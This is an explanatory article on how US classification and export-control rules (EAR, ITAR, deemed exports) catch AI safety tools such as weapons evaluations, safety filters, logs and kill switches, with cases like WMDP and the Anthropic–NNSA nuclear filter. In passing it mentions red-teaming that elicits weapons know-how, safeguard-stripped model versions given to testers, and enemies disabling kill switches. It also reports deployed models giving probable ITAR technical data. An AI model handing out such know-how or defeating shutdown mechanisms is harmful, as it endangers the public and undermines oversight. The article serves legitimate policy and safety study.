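# When secrecy and export-control rules catch AI safety tools

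## Which rules can catch a safety tool, and how?

AI safety tools are the devices, software, records and tests used to prevent, detect or stop harm from an AI system. Developers run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm such as building a weapon or breaking into a computer network. They also add safety filters, separate programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Developers often call these filters "classifiers", a word that means something else in secrecy law. Operators keep logs of what the system did. Some systems also have a kill switch, a means of stopping the system that is either held by someone other than the ordinary operator or reserved for emergencies.

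An AI safety tool often has to contain some of the dangerous information it is meant to guard against. For example, testing a model for weapons knowledge requires questions about weapons, and preferably correct answers to mark it by. Safety work can therefore fall under two bodies of law that governments wrote for weapons, intelligence and sensitive technology. These are secrecy law, which governs who may see information the state wants to protect, and export-control law, which governs what may go to foreigners. Most documented conflicts come from the United States, so the rules below are American unless another country is named.

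### Secrecy rules

Classification is a government's formal marking of information as secret. The White House's *Executive Order 13526 Classified National Security Information* (2009) sets out the US rules. The order remains in force, and a September 2026 notice from the Information Security Oversight Office at the National Archives (ISOO, 2026) still relies on it to define classified information.

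The only people who may classify something for the first time are the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials whom the President designates, and officials with a written delegation. They may do so only if four conditions hold.

- An official with this authority makes the decision.
- The government owns the information, controls it, or had it produced.
- The information falls into one of eight categories, which include weapons of mass destruction, scientific matters relating to national security, and the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems.
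- The official can identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably cause.

The classification level rises with the expected damage, from Confidential to Secret to Top Secret. If there is significant doubt about whether information needs to be classified, the official must not classify it.

The second condition matters most for a private AI company. The order normally doesn't cover a weapons test that the company's own staff write with its own money and for its own use, but it does cover the same test written for an agency. A contractor may be affected even before an official decides whether to classify its work. If an employee produces something that seems to need classification, the employee must protect it as the order prescribes and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide.

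Classification also carries over from one document to another. Under the order's rules on derivative classification, anyone who extracts, paraphrases or summarises classified information must copy its markings to the new text, and needs no classification authority to do so. If an evaluator turns a sentence from a secret report into a test question, the question is secret too. If the question draws on several sources, it stays secret for as long as the source with the longest classification period. The order directs authors to put the secret part in a separate annex "whenever practicable", so that the rest can circulate.

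Under the White House order, an official may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the separate items do not, and that meets the usual standards for classification. Suppose a spreadsheet lists two hundred textbook questions on pathogens and shows which ones a certain model answers correctly. Every question could come from a library, but the results together show what the model can do for an attacker. An official would still have to decide whether to classify the spreadsheet, but a company that tests models for the government cannot assume that its full results are unclassified just because each row is.

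Restricted Data is US nuclear information, broadly on how to design and make nuclear weapons and produce the material for them. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 governs it, rather than Executive Order 13526. It is secret by law from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it first, whoever produces it, including a private company working alone.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) is government information that is not secret but has legally required handling rules. Under the current regulation, in the eCFR's *Controlled Unclassified Information (CUI)* (2016), a law, regulation or government-wide policy must require or permit the control, so an official's general discretion is not enough. A private body's own records are not CUI unless they came from an agency or the body made or held them for one. The regulation binds contractors only through their agreements, but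 these can cover information that a contractor develops itself. The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO) now tells agencies to give every prime contractor whose work requires access to CUI a process for identifying which of the information it develops is CUI. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, describes a rule proposed in June 2026 that would extend safeguarding and incident-reporting duties, which have traditionally applied to defence contractors, to contractors of civilian agencies.

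### Export rules

Most of the relevant controls come from two sets of regulations. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) are stricter and cover military items. The table draws on Cremean (2025), in *AI Export Controls*, for the legal structure and on Boston College's *Key Definitions* for the treatment of citizenship.

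| | EAR | ITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 |
| Administered by | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls, State Department |
| List | Commerce Control List | US Munitions List |
| Term for controlled know-how | "Technology" | "Technical data" |
| Where know-how "goes" when a foreign person in the US receives it | Country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence | Every country where the person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residence |

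The EAR apply to nearly everything in the United States and to US-origin items anywhere in the world, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (text current to August 2026). They can also apply to a foreign product if controlled American content makes up more than 25 per cent of its value, or more than 10 per cent for a few heavily restricted destinations. A monitoring program written in Britain around controlled American software could therefore need American permission to be exported. But an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence. Items not on the Commerce Control List are labelled EAR99 and need a licence only where another part of the regulations requires one.

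For AI safety, controls on know-how usually matter more than controls on goods. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among states, defines "technology" as specific information necessary to develop, produce or use a product. The controls apply only if the information is "required" to reach the performance that put the product on the list. Much safety writing does not meet that test. The percentage of harmful requests that a model refuses, for example, helps nobody build anything, and under the EAR, information outside the definition of technology is not subject to the regulations. A correct, detailed answer about producing a controlled item may meet it. The ITAR also control assistance. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, points out that an American who assists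 or trains a foreign person in making or using a listed military item needs authorisation even if the AI technology involved is uncontrolled.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* counts releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export, which it calls a "deemed export". Foreign persons are, broadly, entities not organised in the United States and people who are not US citizens, permanent residents or protected refugees. *Deemed Export*, guidance from SLAC, the Stanford accelerator laboratory, lists the ordinary ways of making a release: letting someone read the plans, talking or writing to them, or training them hands-on with controlled equipment. A testing team with one foreign member can therefore need a licence to discuss controlled know-how at its weekly meeting.

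The deemed-export rule does not cover object code, the version of a program that a machine executes. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites BIS's 2016 explanation that a brief look at an item is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access to technology. It remains unsettled whether a prompt to an AI model and its reply amount to a release.

An item that is not on the Commerce Control List can still need a licence. CSET describes "catch-all" controls, which for more than thirty years have barred the unlicensed export of any US-origin item if the exporter knows that it will support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles. An exporter counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability of such use or deliberately avoids finding out. Even when the exporter has no such knowledge, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can impose a licence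 requirement by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a named transaction now needs a licence. The letter can be confidential, and it can cover something that needed no licence the day before; a BIS rule (2008) even stops goods already in transit. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter to restrict two of Anthropic's Claude models. A developer whose safety tool is not on the list therefore cannot be sure that the tool will still be exportable without a licence next month.

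### What publication changes

The most useful exclusions for researchers cover openly shared work. The EAR do not apply to information and software that are published or that arise from fundamental research. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* describes fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly. The EAR also exclude published patents, university catalogue courses and non-proprietary system descriptions. SIPRI reports that the multilateral lists have similar general exemptions for basic scientific research and information in the public domain. The ITAR also exclude public-domain information.

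These exclusions fit safety work awkwardly. A laboratory that posts its complete set of weapons questions online has a good claim to the exclusion for published information, but one that withholds the same questions to avoid instructing an attacker has a much weaker claim. The more careful laboratory therefore carries the heavier legal burden. This is odd as policy, but it follows from rules that protect the free circulation of knowledge.

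Publication does not always exempt a tool from these rules. It does not exempt hardware, and an unauthorised disclosure does not declassify a government secret. CSET notes that some EAR controls apply to what Americans do rather than to the item, so a US person who supports a foreign weapons programme breaks the law even if all the material used is public.

### The missing category for model weights

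Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, which together with its architecture make up the working system. They matter here because a safety filter is often a model with its own weights, and because some outside tests need the weights rather than access through a chat window. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have created an export category for the weights of advanced closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025, and the new administration said that it had "stifled American innovation".

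It is unclear what will replace the rule. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Commerce probably could not have put the two Claude models into a list category in June 2026 instead of sending a letter, because the category meant for weights had gone with the rule. Cremean, writing in late 2025, found that American AI controls had concentrated on hardware. Unpublished weights of US origin are still subject to the EAR, the catch-all controls cover them, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can send a letter. BIS can also control items temporarily under the 0Y521 series of its list while it decides where they belong. A developer who wants to send a safety filter abroad thus faces powers that officials can use at short notice, which are harder to plan for than a published technical threshold.

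### Three routes of capture

A safety tool can come under these rules by its content, by its design or by its location.

A rule catches a tool by its content when the tool holds or reveals controlled information. For example, an evaluator might ask a model how to produce a listed chemical agent and get a correct, detailed answer. The test transcript would then contain production know-how, and sending it to a colleague abroad may need a licence.

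The rules can apply to a model's answer even if the evaluator wanted the model to refuse. Evaluators can remove the answer and share only the score, but then others can't check the scoring. An official may also decide that the collected scores from a government test are revealing on their own.

Capture by design happens when a part or function of the tool is on a control list. For example, a hardware kill switch that receives its shutdown command over an encrypted link can fall under the Commerce Control List's entries for encryption equipment, even though its only job is to turn something off.

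The EAR include a licence exception for encryption, a standing permission that replaces case-by-case licences when stated conditions are met, so the maker of a captured tool may have to make a filing rather than be refused a licence. Software "specially designed or modified" for a controlled item is a harder case, and SIPRI says states interpret that test differently. The test probably covers a shutdown program written for a particular missile's guidance system, and probably doesn't cover one that works with any server. Tailoring a safety mechanism closely to its machine is usually good engineering, but it can make the mechanism more likely to meet the test.

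A safety tool can be caught because of where it runs, since a tool inside a controlled system falls under that system's handling rules. For example, a log on a classified network might record every prompt that analysts send to a model and every reply. An outside safety researcher without a clearance could not read that log, even if most of it were routine questions about spelling and spreadsheets.

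ISOO's March 2026 notice on AI bars agency personnel from entering classified information or CUI into any AI system connected to the internet or to unaccredited environments (ISOO, 2026). An agency that wants AI help with such material therefore has to run the model on a protected network and monitor it there. Oversight of these networks is also tightening. Akin's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) summarises a June 2026 memorandum that sets a new security framework for them and makes the National Security Agency the national manager for their cybersecurity. The classification order protects information, not the disks that store it, so a log line about spelling isn't secret just because it is stored on a protected network. But somebody with a clearance has to read the log to establish that, and a busy system can write lines far faster than people can review them.

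### The case for the rules

There is a strong security argument for restricting each of these tools. A good test set for weapons knowledge separates methods that work from those that fail, which an amateur cannot do without help. In June 2026 the White House ordered agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The secrecy makes sense, because attackers could use a public list of what such a test measures to decide what to try.

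A log shows what an organisation's analysts ask about, and so what they know and worry about. ISOO gives foreign intelligence collection as a reason for protecting even unclassified government information. A rival could also use a stolen log for distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The log would supply both the questions and the answers, so the rival would not need to query the model. A kill switch is a built-in way to shut a system down. An enemy who learns its design can try to trigger it at the worst moment, or disable it before an attack that the operators would otherwise have stopped.

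A protective purpose does not by itself exempt an item from control. The EAR's exclusions for information and software depend on matters such as publication, fundamental research and teaching, and none depends on whether the item is meant to protect. The classification order lists protective work among the things that officials may classify, including programmes for safeguarding nuclear materials and the vulnerabilities of "protection services". This makes sense because a test set is equally useful to whoever holds it, and a licensing officer cannot tell from a file what its next reader will do with it.

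The same order forbids officials to classify information to hide error or prevent embarrassment, which should protect a record of an AI system's failures. However, an outside researcher who suspects that an agency has hidden a bad test result has no formal right to challenge the marking, because that right belongs only to authorised holders of the information.

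## Can a company test a model for weapons knowledge without breaking export law?

A company usually can, but it may have to exclude some of the people best qualified to do the testing. If an American company questions its own model about dangerous pathogens and only US citizens and permanent residents see the answers, there is no export. If a colleague who is neither reads an answer containing controlled know-how, the company has made a "deemed export" and may need a licence. Biological and chemical tests are the clearest examples of this problem. Nuclear tests can also involve information that is secret by law, and cyber tests use tools that have their own entries on the control list.

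Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), a law professor and two former State Department lawyers, argue in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that export-control rules can apply to an evaluation that an American company runs in good faith and entirely inside the United States. They conclude that rules written to stop the spread of biological weapons may be making such weapons more likely.

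### How an evaluation produces controlled know-how

In biology, the Commerce Department's EAR control proprietary information on how to produce certain pathogens and toxins. The State Department's ITAR cover biological agents designed or modified for military use, and technical data about them. An evaluation can generate either kind of information at each of its five steps.

The first step is writing the prompts. A bare question about how to make a toxin doesn't explain how to do it, but evaluators write more than bare questions. Bloomfield and colleagues, drawing on Anthropic's description of its own tests, list multistep tasks in which the model designs a sequence and drafts the laboratory protocol for it, short-answer questions, exercises with harmless organisms that stand in for dangerous ones, and long conversations about planning an attack. A multistep task may have to include a starting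 point, and a short-answer question needs a correct answer for grading. If a specialist writes that answer from unpublished experience, the company may hold controlled know-how before the model has produced any output.

Next the evaluators elicit answers. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that both sets of rules define controlled information by what it enables, regardless of who or what produced it. An answer may still be controlled if the model learned from public text, because a model can combine facts from a dozen published papers into a working procedure that none of them contains. Some of what it learned from the open internet may not even count as public domain, since the ITAR recognise only certain channels of publication. And a reply to one user's prompt is not a publication, even if anyone could have typed the same prompt.

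Grading the model's answers can also release controlled information. A procedure that would fail in the laboratory may well fall outside the controls, because it is hard to describe as necessary for producing anything. But a specialist must read the procedure to find out whether it would work, and if it would and the specialist is foreign, the release has already happened. A careful company would therefore treat every promising transcript as controlled until a US person has checked it. The grader's comments can also add know-how, because a note explaining which step is wrong and why supplies what the model lacked.

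The fourth step is reporting the results. A percentage score is safe to share in almost any form. But evaluators also record how easily users can get round the model's safeguards, and a safety team that wants executives to delay a launch will want to show them one of the model's actual answers. A report that includes that answer may need the same handling as the transcript.

The last step is repairing the safeguards. Engineers who train a safety filter need examples of what it should block, and the best examples are the answers the evaluation just produced. Bloomfield and colleagues note that this work can also involve controlled transfers. It may bring in more people than the testing did, because the engineers who build filters are not usually the biologists who wrote the questions.

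Most of what an evaluation produces is probably not controlled, but sorting it takes expert time. According to Just Security, deciding whether a piece of information is controlled takes hours, and an evaluation can generate thousands of answers in an afternoon.

### Foreign experts and slow licences

Many leading biosecurity specialists are citizens of Canada, Britain or EU countries. Bloomfield and colleagues cite a paper in *Science*, by researchers working in the United States, Switzerland and Britain, that exposed and helped patch a weakness in how companies screen orders for synthetic DNA. Developers also hire outside evaluators, such as Deloitte Consulting and Nemesys Insights, and work with the British government's institute for testing frontier models, now called the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). These teams often include foreign nationals.

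A licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes developers to finish an evaluation in weeks. A company without a licence can postpone its release, restrict the testing to US persons and lose some of the best testers, or go ahead and risk penalties. A single evaluation might need several authorisations, for different people and from two agencies with different criteria. The article raises the concern that some companies will respond by testing less.

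Delay is less of a problem for a company that plans ahead. By the same account, both agencies can issue authorisations that last several years and cover repeated transfers to named foreign parties. A developer that obtained one last year can use it for this year's model. But it doesn't help with a specialist called in because the model did something unexpected, or with an outside firm that joined the project last week. Another reviewer is arguably most valuable in those cases.

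There is little evidence that the rules have changed how anyone tests models. Bloomfield and colleagues give no example of a licence delaying an evaluation. Earlier workshop proceedings, *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), report that many laboratories dealt with the ITAR by testing models only on information that the rules don't control. If that is still common, it is a bigger problem than delay, because nobody has tested those models on the most dangerous material. But the proceedings don't name the laboratories, and company practice may have changed in the three years since.

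The clearest statement from a developer is in a letter of 27 October 2025 to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy from Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer. Lehane asked the office to direct BIS and the State Department's export directorate either to provide general authorisations for exports and deemed exports "related to AI safety work" in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other sensitive domains, or to confirm that such work needs no authorisation. The stated aim was to let companies test with vetted personnel without a lengthy licence process.

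A general authorisation would permit this work as something the law covers, usually on conditions. Confirming that no authorisation is needed would mean reading the rules as never having covered it, which is hard to reconcile with the text of the deemed-export rule when a transcript contains controlled know-how. OpenAI's request is also loosely drawn, since vetting is the only safeguard it mentions. In the next item of the letter, by contrast, OpenAI asks the Justice Department for immunity when companies test models for child-abuse material, but only under strict containment and with protocols that specialists have cleared. The letter does not give the number of licences sought or tests delayed, so it shows that a large developer regards the rules as an obstacle but not how large an obstacle they have been.

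### One transcript, two colleagues

Suppose an American evaluator in San Francisco has a transcript in which a model correctly explains how to produce a listed pathogen. The explanation has never been published. She wants a second opinion from two colleagues in the same office, a Canadian and a South African, both on work visas. The table is based on the account by Bloomfield and colleagues.

| Content of the transcript | Canadian colleague | South African colleague |
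|---|---|---|
| Know-how under the EAR | No licence, if the control-list entry exempts Australia Group members | BIS licence, unless an exception applies |
| Technical data under the ITAR | State Department authorisation | State Department authorisation |

Under the EAR, sharing the transcript with the Canadian counts as an export to Canada. Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose 43 members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports. The EAR have listed these members as Country Group A:3 since at least 2011 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), and they require no licence to export certain biological technologies to them. Because this exemption doesn't cover all biological technologies, the evaluator still has to match the transcript to an entry on the control list and check that entry's requirements for Canada.

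South Africa is not a member, so sharing the same transcript with a colleague from South Africa in the same office will probably require a BIS licence. An exception covers foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation, but only for that government's official use. It could help if the colleague worked for such an agency, but it does not cover an employee of an AI company that is preparing a product for sale.

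If the transcript instead describes an agent modified for military use, the ITAR apply and the evaluator needs State Department authorisation for both colleagues. The ITAR have exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these don't cover controlled information about biological agents.

The two sets of rules also treat dual citizens differently. If the Canadian was born in South Africa and keeps both passports, the EAR treat him as a Canadian, while the ITAR treat him as a South African as well. If either colleague becomes a permanent resident of the United States, sharing the transcript with that person no longer counts as a deemed export, even though the transcript and the person's expertise are the same as before.

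A second set of rules can apply when results are sent between countries. *Owning the Code, Losing Control*, an analysis by the British barrister Azman, argues that British law may require a licence for an AI system if it is technically capable enough, or if the exporter has reason to think that somebody could use its output in a weapons programme. An evaluator in London who sends transcripts back to California has to consider British law as well.

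### Could a tester be accused of helping to build a weapon?

The EAR also bar "US persons" (broadly, American citizens, residents and companies) anywhere in the world from supporting work on weapons of mass destruction without a licence, even if no controlled item is transferred. According to the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, these limits apply only where other licence requirements do not already cover the activity.

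The restriction on helping with chemical or biological weapons has broadened over time. The 2011 Code of Federal Regulations barred help that a person knew "will directly assist" in making or using them. An expansion in March 2021 specified which kinds of support count, according to the law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Don't forget expansion under US export controls of restrictions on US persons*. Bloomfield and colleagues quote the current standard, which covers any service that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" the design, development or production of biological weapons. BIS can notify people that a particular activity needs a licence, but under its regulation the lack of a notice does not excuse them from needing one.

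This might understandably worry a tester, whose job is to get a model to describe steps towards a weapon. If she succeeds, she has deliberately produced a usable description that did not exist before. "May assist" is a low threshold, and the EAR's broad test of what a person "knows" lowers it further. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) gives the maximum penalties for export violations as $300,000 per violation in civil cases and 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

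Even so, the fear is probably misplaced. Bloomfield and colleagues think such testing should not count as a violation, because testing a system to prevent misuse is fundamentally different from developing a weapon. The wording of the rule supports them, since it covers support for weapons work, and an ordinary evaluation has no such work behind it. They cite no prosecution of a good-faith tester. But they worry that the rule will deter researchers anyway, and a researcher can reasonably refuse to risk prison over how a prosecutor will read the word "benefit". BIS could remove most of this fear with a paragraph of guidance.

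### Designing a test that stays outside the rules

One way to avoid needing an export licence is to leave controlled material out of the test. The best-documented attempt is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), a set of 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that cost more than $200,000 to develop. Li, Pan and colleagues released it publicly in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) because developers' own weapons evaluations were private, which prevented outside researchers from working on the problem.

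The team asked about knowledge close to the dangerous part, such as a precursor to it, a neighbouring topic or a single component. Specialists in each field flagged questions they thought too sensitive, and the team dropped those immediately. Most of the concern was about biology and chemistry, so two further specialists checked every question in those subjects. Finally, the team assessed the publication against both the ITAR and the EAR with help from outside lawyers.

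A test without the sensitive material may fail to measure what matters. Li and colleagues checked this using 122 biology questions that they had removed from the public test as too sensitive and kept as a private set. They gave both sets to two open models, before and after applying a technique meant to make the models forget hazardous knowledge. Each model's accuracy was similar on both sets, which suggests that the public test is a reasonable stand-in. But the evidence is fairly narrow, covering one subject, one question format and two models of modest size by today's standards. Multiple-choice questions also cannot show whether a model could guide somebody through a long procedure.

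A more serious limit is that the benchmark is mainly useful for clearing weak models, and later results show that models are no longer weak. Li and colleagues explain that a low score means a model probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score doesn't show that it is dangerous, since it may be unable to combine what it knows. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives four models' scores on the current biology and chemistry sets, which have 1,273 and 408 questions. The models scored 78 to 86 per cent in biology and 65 to 77 per cent in chemistry, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which also uses the chemistry set, warns that higher accuracy does not by itself demonstrate the ability to make chemical weapons.

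So a developer whose model scores 86 per cent has learned only that it needs a harder test. That test will involve complete procedures and unpublished answers, and it will have to stay private for safety. As models improve, more of the useful testing therefore falls within reach of export law. I would not read this as a criticism of WMDP, which never claimed to do more.

### Liability as a reason to test

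Export law also gives companies a motive to test. If a public model gives controlled know-how to a foreign user, Just Security argues that the exporter is most plausibly the company that built the model and gave the user access. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to determine and control the sending of an item, and the user cannot be the exporter because the user receives the information. Civil liability is strict, so the government need not prove intent, and a user's tricking the model with a clever prompt does not automatically excuse the company. As the Harvard Law Review essay pointed out, it is unsettled whether an ordinary exchange with a chatbot amounts to a release at all, but a cautious company would not want the question decided in a case against it.

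To find out whether this exposure is real, the Law Reform Institute, where Khawam and Schnabel work, tested publicly available models from four leading American developers. It had help from an expert who had previously analysed for the State Department whether items fall under the ITAR. The testers asked plain questions in several categories of the US Munitions List and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category.

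The result is a concrete example of the legal problem, but it has limits. The institute presents it as a proof of concept. Nobody built anything to check that the answers were correct, and "probably controlled" was an expert's judgement, not a State Department ruling. The institute has also kept the categories secret to avoid giving others a roadmap, which is sensible but prevents outsiders from repeating the test. Because the institute campaigns for reform in this area, confirmation from someone with no stake in the outcome would be useful.

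Bloomfield and colleagues accept that liability can push firms to test, so long as the testing is itself lawful. The difference between civil and criminal penalties creates a further difficulty. Under strict civil liability, a company gains nothing by staying ignorant of what its model can do. But criminal liability requires wilfulness, so an internal report showing that the model explains controlled production methods would be damaging evidence if the company released the model anyway. A nervous legal department could wrongly conclude that it is safer not to commission the report. A rule that gave companies credit for testing and fixing their models would remove this incentive.

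Blocking everything controlled would not work either. Just Security notes that the two sets of rules cover aerospace, advanced manufacturing and many other fields, so a model that refused every controlled topic would be useless to many engineers. To filter more selectively, a company would need to know each user's nationality and location, which users can falsify, and whether the particular answer had already been published.

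### Guidance, safe harbour and the risk of abuse

Bloomfield and colleagues propose that both agencies start by issuing guidance. In it, the agencies would confirm that genuine biosecurity evaluations serve American security interests, explain which licences suit them, including long-term ones, and promise faster review with guaranteed response times. They would also state that such evaluations need no licence under the limits on US persons. None of this requires a new regulation, and it would directly address the tester's fear of prison. The South African colleague would still need a licence, but might get it sooner.

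For her they propose a safe harbour, consisting of a new licence exception under the EAR and a matching exemption under the ITAR. Approved organisations could then test with foreign specialists without asking permission each time. The authors suggest possible conditions:

- The foreign specialists come from specified low-risk countries.
- The organisation has biosecurity protocols and screens its staff.
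- It keeps its evaluation records for the government to inspect.
- Auditors check periodically that it meets the conditions.

They want the agencies to treat chemical, radiological and nuclear tests the same way, since companies usually run them alongside the biological ones. The first condition could defeat part of the exception's purpose. Many people from low-risk countries can already receive some EAR know-how without a licence, so for biology the exception would add most under the ITAR, which has no such concession. The exception might not help the South African, depending on how the agencies drew up the list.

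A safe harbour also carries risks. A company might describe ordinary product development as evaluation to share controlled know-how with a cheaper team abroad. A foreign intelligence service might place somebody at an approved evaluator, where staff collect the most dangerous answers a model can give. Screening and audits reduce both risks. The record-keeping condition increases a third, because anyone who breaks into an organisation's servers could steal the transcripts it must keep for inspectors.

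The critics of the present rules still accept some controls. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five tiers of restriction for newly created pathogen data, with no limits on the great majority and strict limits on data that could help a model learn to design more dangerous viruses. For the strictest tiers, it recommends trusted research environments, where approved users run their programs on the data and take away only checked results. The same arrangement would make evaluation transcripts much harder to steal. A company would still need a licence to let a foreign specialist read a controlled answer inside the environment, because reading the answer counts as receiving it.

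Just Security recommends technology control plans, which companies can adopt without waiting for the government. Universities and defence contractors already use them to decide who may see controlled material. For an AI developer, such a plan would include logs of staff use of internal models, personnel screening, secure storage, training and audits. The company could then keep foreign staff on most of the work and send the few controlled transcripts to people allowed to read them. This is workable for a large developer with an export lawyer, but a small evaluation firm with six employees, three of them foreign, may have nobody available to grade those transcripts.

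When Just Security's article appeared, neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs, and it is unclear whether either has done so since. Yet the federal AI Action Plan calls for agencies to build and maintain national-security evaluations of AI with research institutions, according to the Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*.

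BIS's actions on AI and biology have mainly added controls. In January 2025 it restricted exports of certain laboratory instruments because, as the think tank FDD (2025) explains, they produce high-quality data for training AI systems that design biological products. The rule also covers the know-how for developing and producing those instruments, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Laboratory Instruments to Address Biotech Risks*. Dress (2025) reported in *US Commerce hears export control pitch on cloud labs amid AI-biotech fears* that a Commerce Department advisory committee heard a proposal in June 2025 for controls on cloud laboratories.

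The Commerce Department can also grant relief quickly, as its June 2026 letters on two Claude models show. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a letter of 26 June exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for the more specialised of the two models. That relief covered one company and one model, and it came by letter rather than through a rule that other evaluators could rely on.

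## What happens when the safety test itself is secret?

A company can test its model for biological knowledge if it keeps the controlled answers away from foreign colleagues. The most sensitive nuclear knowledge is harder to test for. Information on how to design a nuclear weapon is Restricted Data, so a company without security clearances and an approved place to store it can't lawfully hold it, even if a physicist on its staff worked it out. Such a company can ask its model how to build a bomb, but it can't keep the answers it would need to grade the reply.

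The US government has the answers, so it can test the model itself and tell the company what it found, or give the company a version of its knowledge that leaves out the secrets. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, has done both with Anthropic.

### How Anthropic and the NNSA made a nuclear filter

According to Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* (August 2025), NNSA staff spent a year trying to get dangerous answers out of Claude models in a secure environment. Axios reported on this work in *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), a month after President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings.

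The NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's team, who used it to build a safety filter that labels conversations as they happen.

Checking the filter was awkward because the NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations, so they used artificial conversations. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated hundreds more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the filter and sent the results to the agency, which checked the filter's scores against the correct labels. The company then adjusted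 the filter and repeated the process.

In this preliminary testing, the filter caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly.

The absence of false alarms in the test is only weak evidence that they would be rare in use. All the errors were missed weapons queries. The filter missed 5.2 per cent of those queries, and its error rate on the whole set was 3.8 per cent, so weapons queries made up about 73 per cent of the prompts (3.8 divided by 5.2). If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A filter that wrongly flags 3.7 per cent of harmless prompts would still have a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of those 80 (0.963 to the power of 80 is about 0.05). On a real service, where nearly everyone who mentions nuclear weapons is a student or has been reading the news, that rate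 would produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

Anthropic runs the filter on a percentage of Claude traffic, where it has raised some false alarms. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about those events. A second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The filter also caught deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic's post gives no detection or error rates for real traffic, and all its figures come from the company itself.

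Outsiders can't check much of this because the post leaves out the indicators and the test prompts. Anthropic said it would share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other developers could copy it. The Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* publishes material only after experts have reviewed it, because publications on this subject can be hazardous. Rival developers may therefore be able to learn how the filter works when university physicists can't.

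Neither partner can fully check the filter alone. The NNSA, which knows what questions matter to a weapons programme, checked it on artificial conversations. Anthropic sees real conversations but doesn't know what the agency left off the list. If naming a step in weapon design would reveal a secret, the agency may have omitted that step, and the filter could miss questions about it. Only the NNSA can know whether the list has such omissions.

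### What has CAISI tested?

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute. On 5 May 2026, it announced agreements that let it evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers frequently give CAISI versions with reduced or removed safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do even if the public version would refuse. Specialists from other agencies can take part in the testing.

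CAISI reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that remained unreleased. The count appears to include tests done after release as well as before. CAISI did not say how many were classified, so the figure does not show that 40 secret tests took place. It said the agreements "support testing in classified environments", which means such testing is possible. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) went further, reporting that the models "will be tested" in such environments.

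A tester can't run a classified test on the developer's ordinary servers, because sending a secret question to those servers discloses it, and the servers may log it. The model therefore has to run on a protected government network or a government-approved equivalent. A developer that agrees to such a test may have to hand over its model weights, or at least install the model somewhere its own engineers can't freely inspect.

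### The order of 2 June 2026

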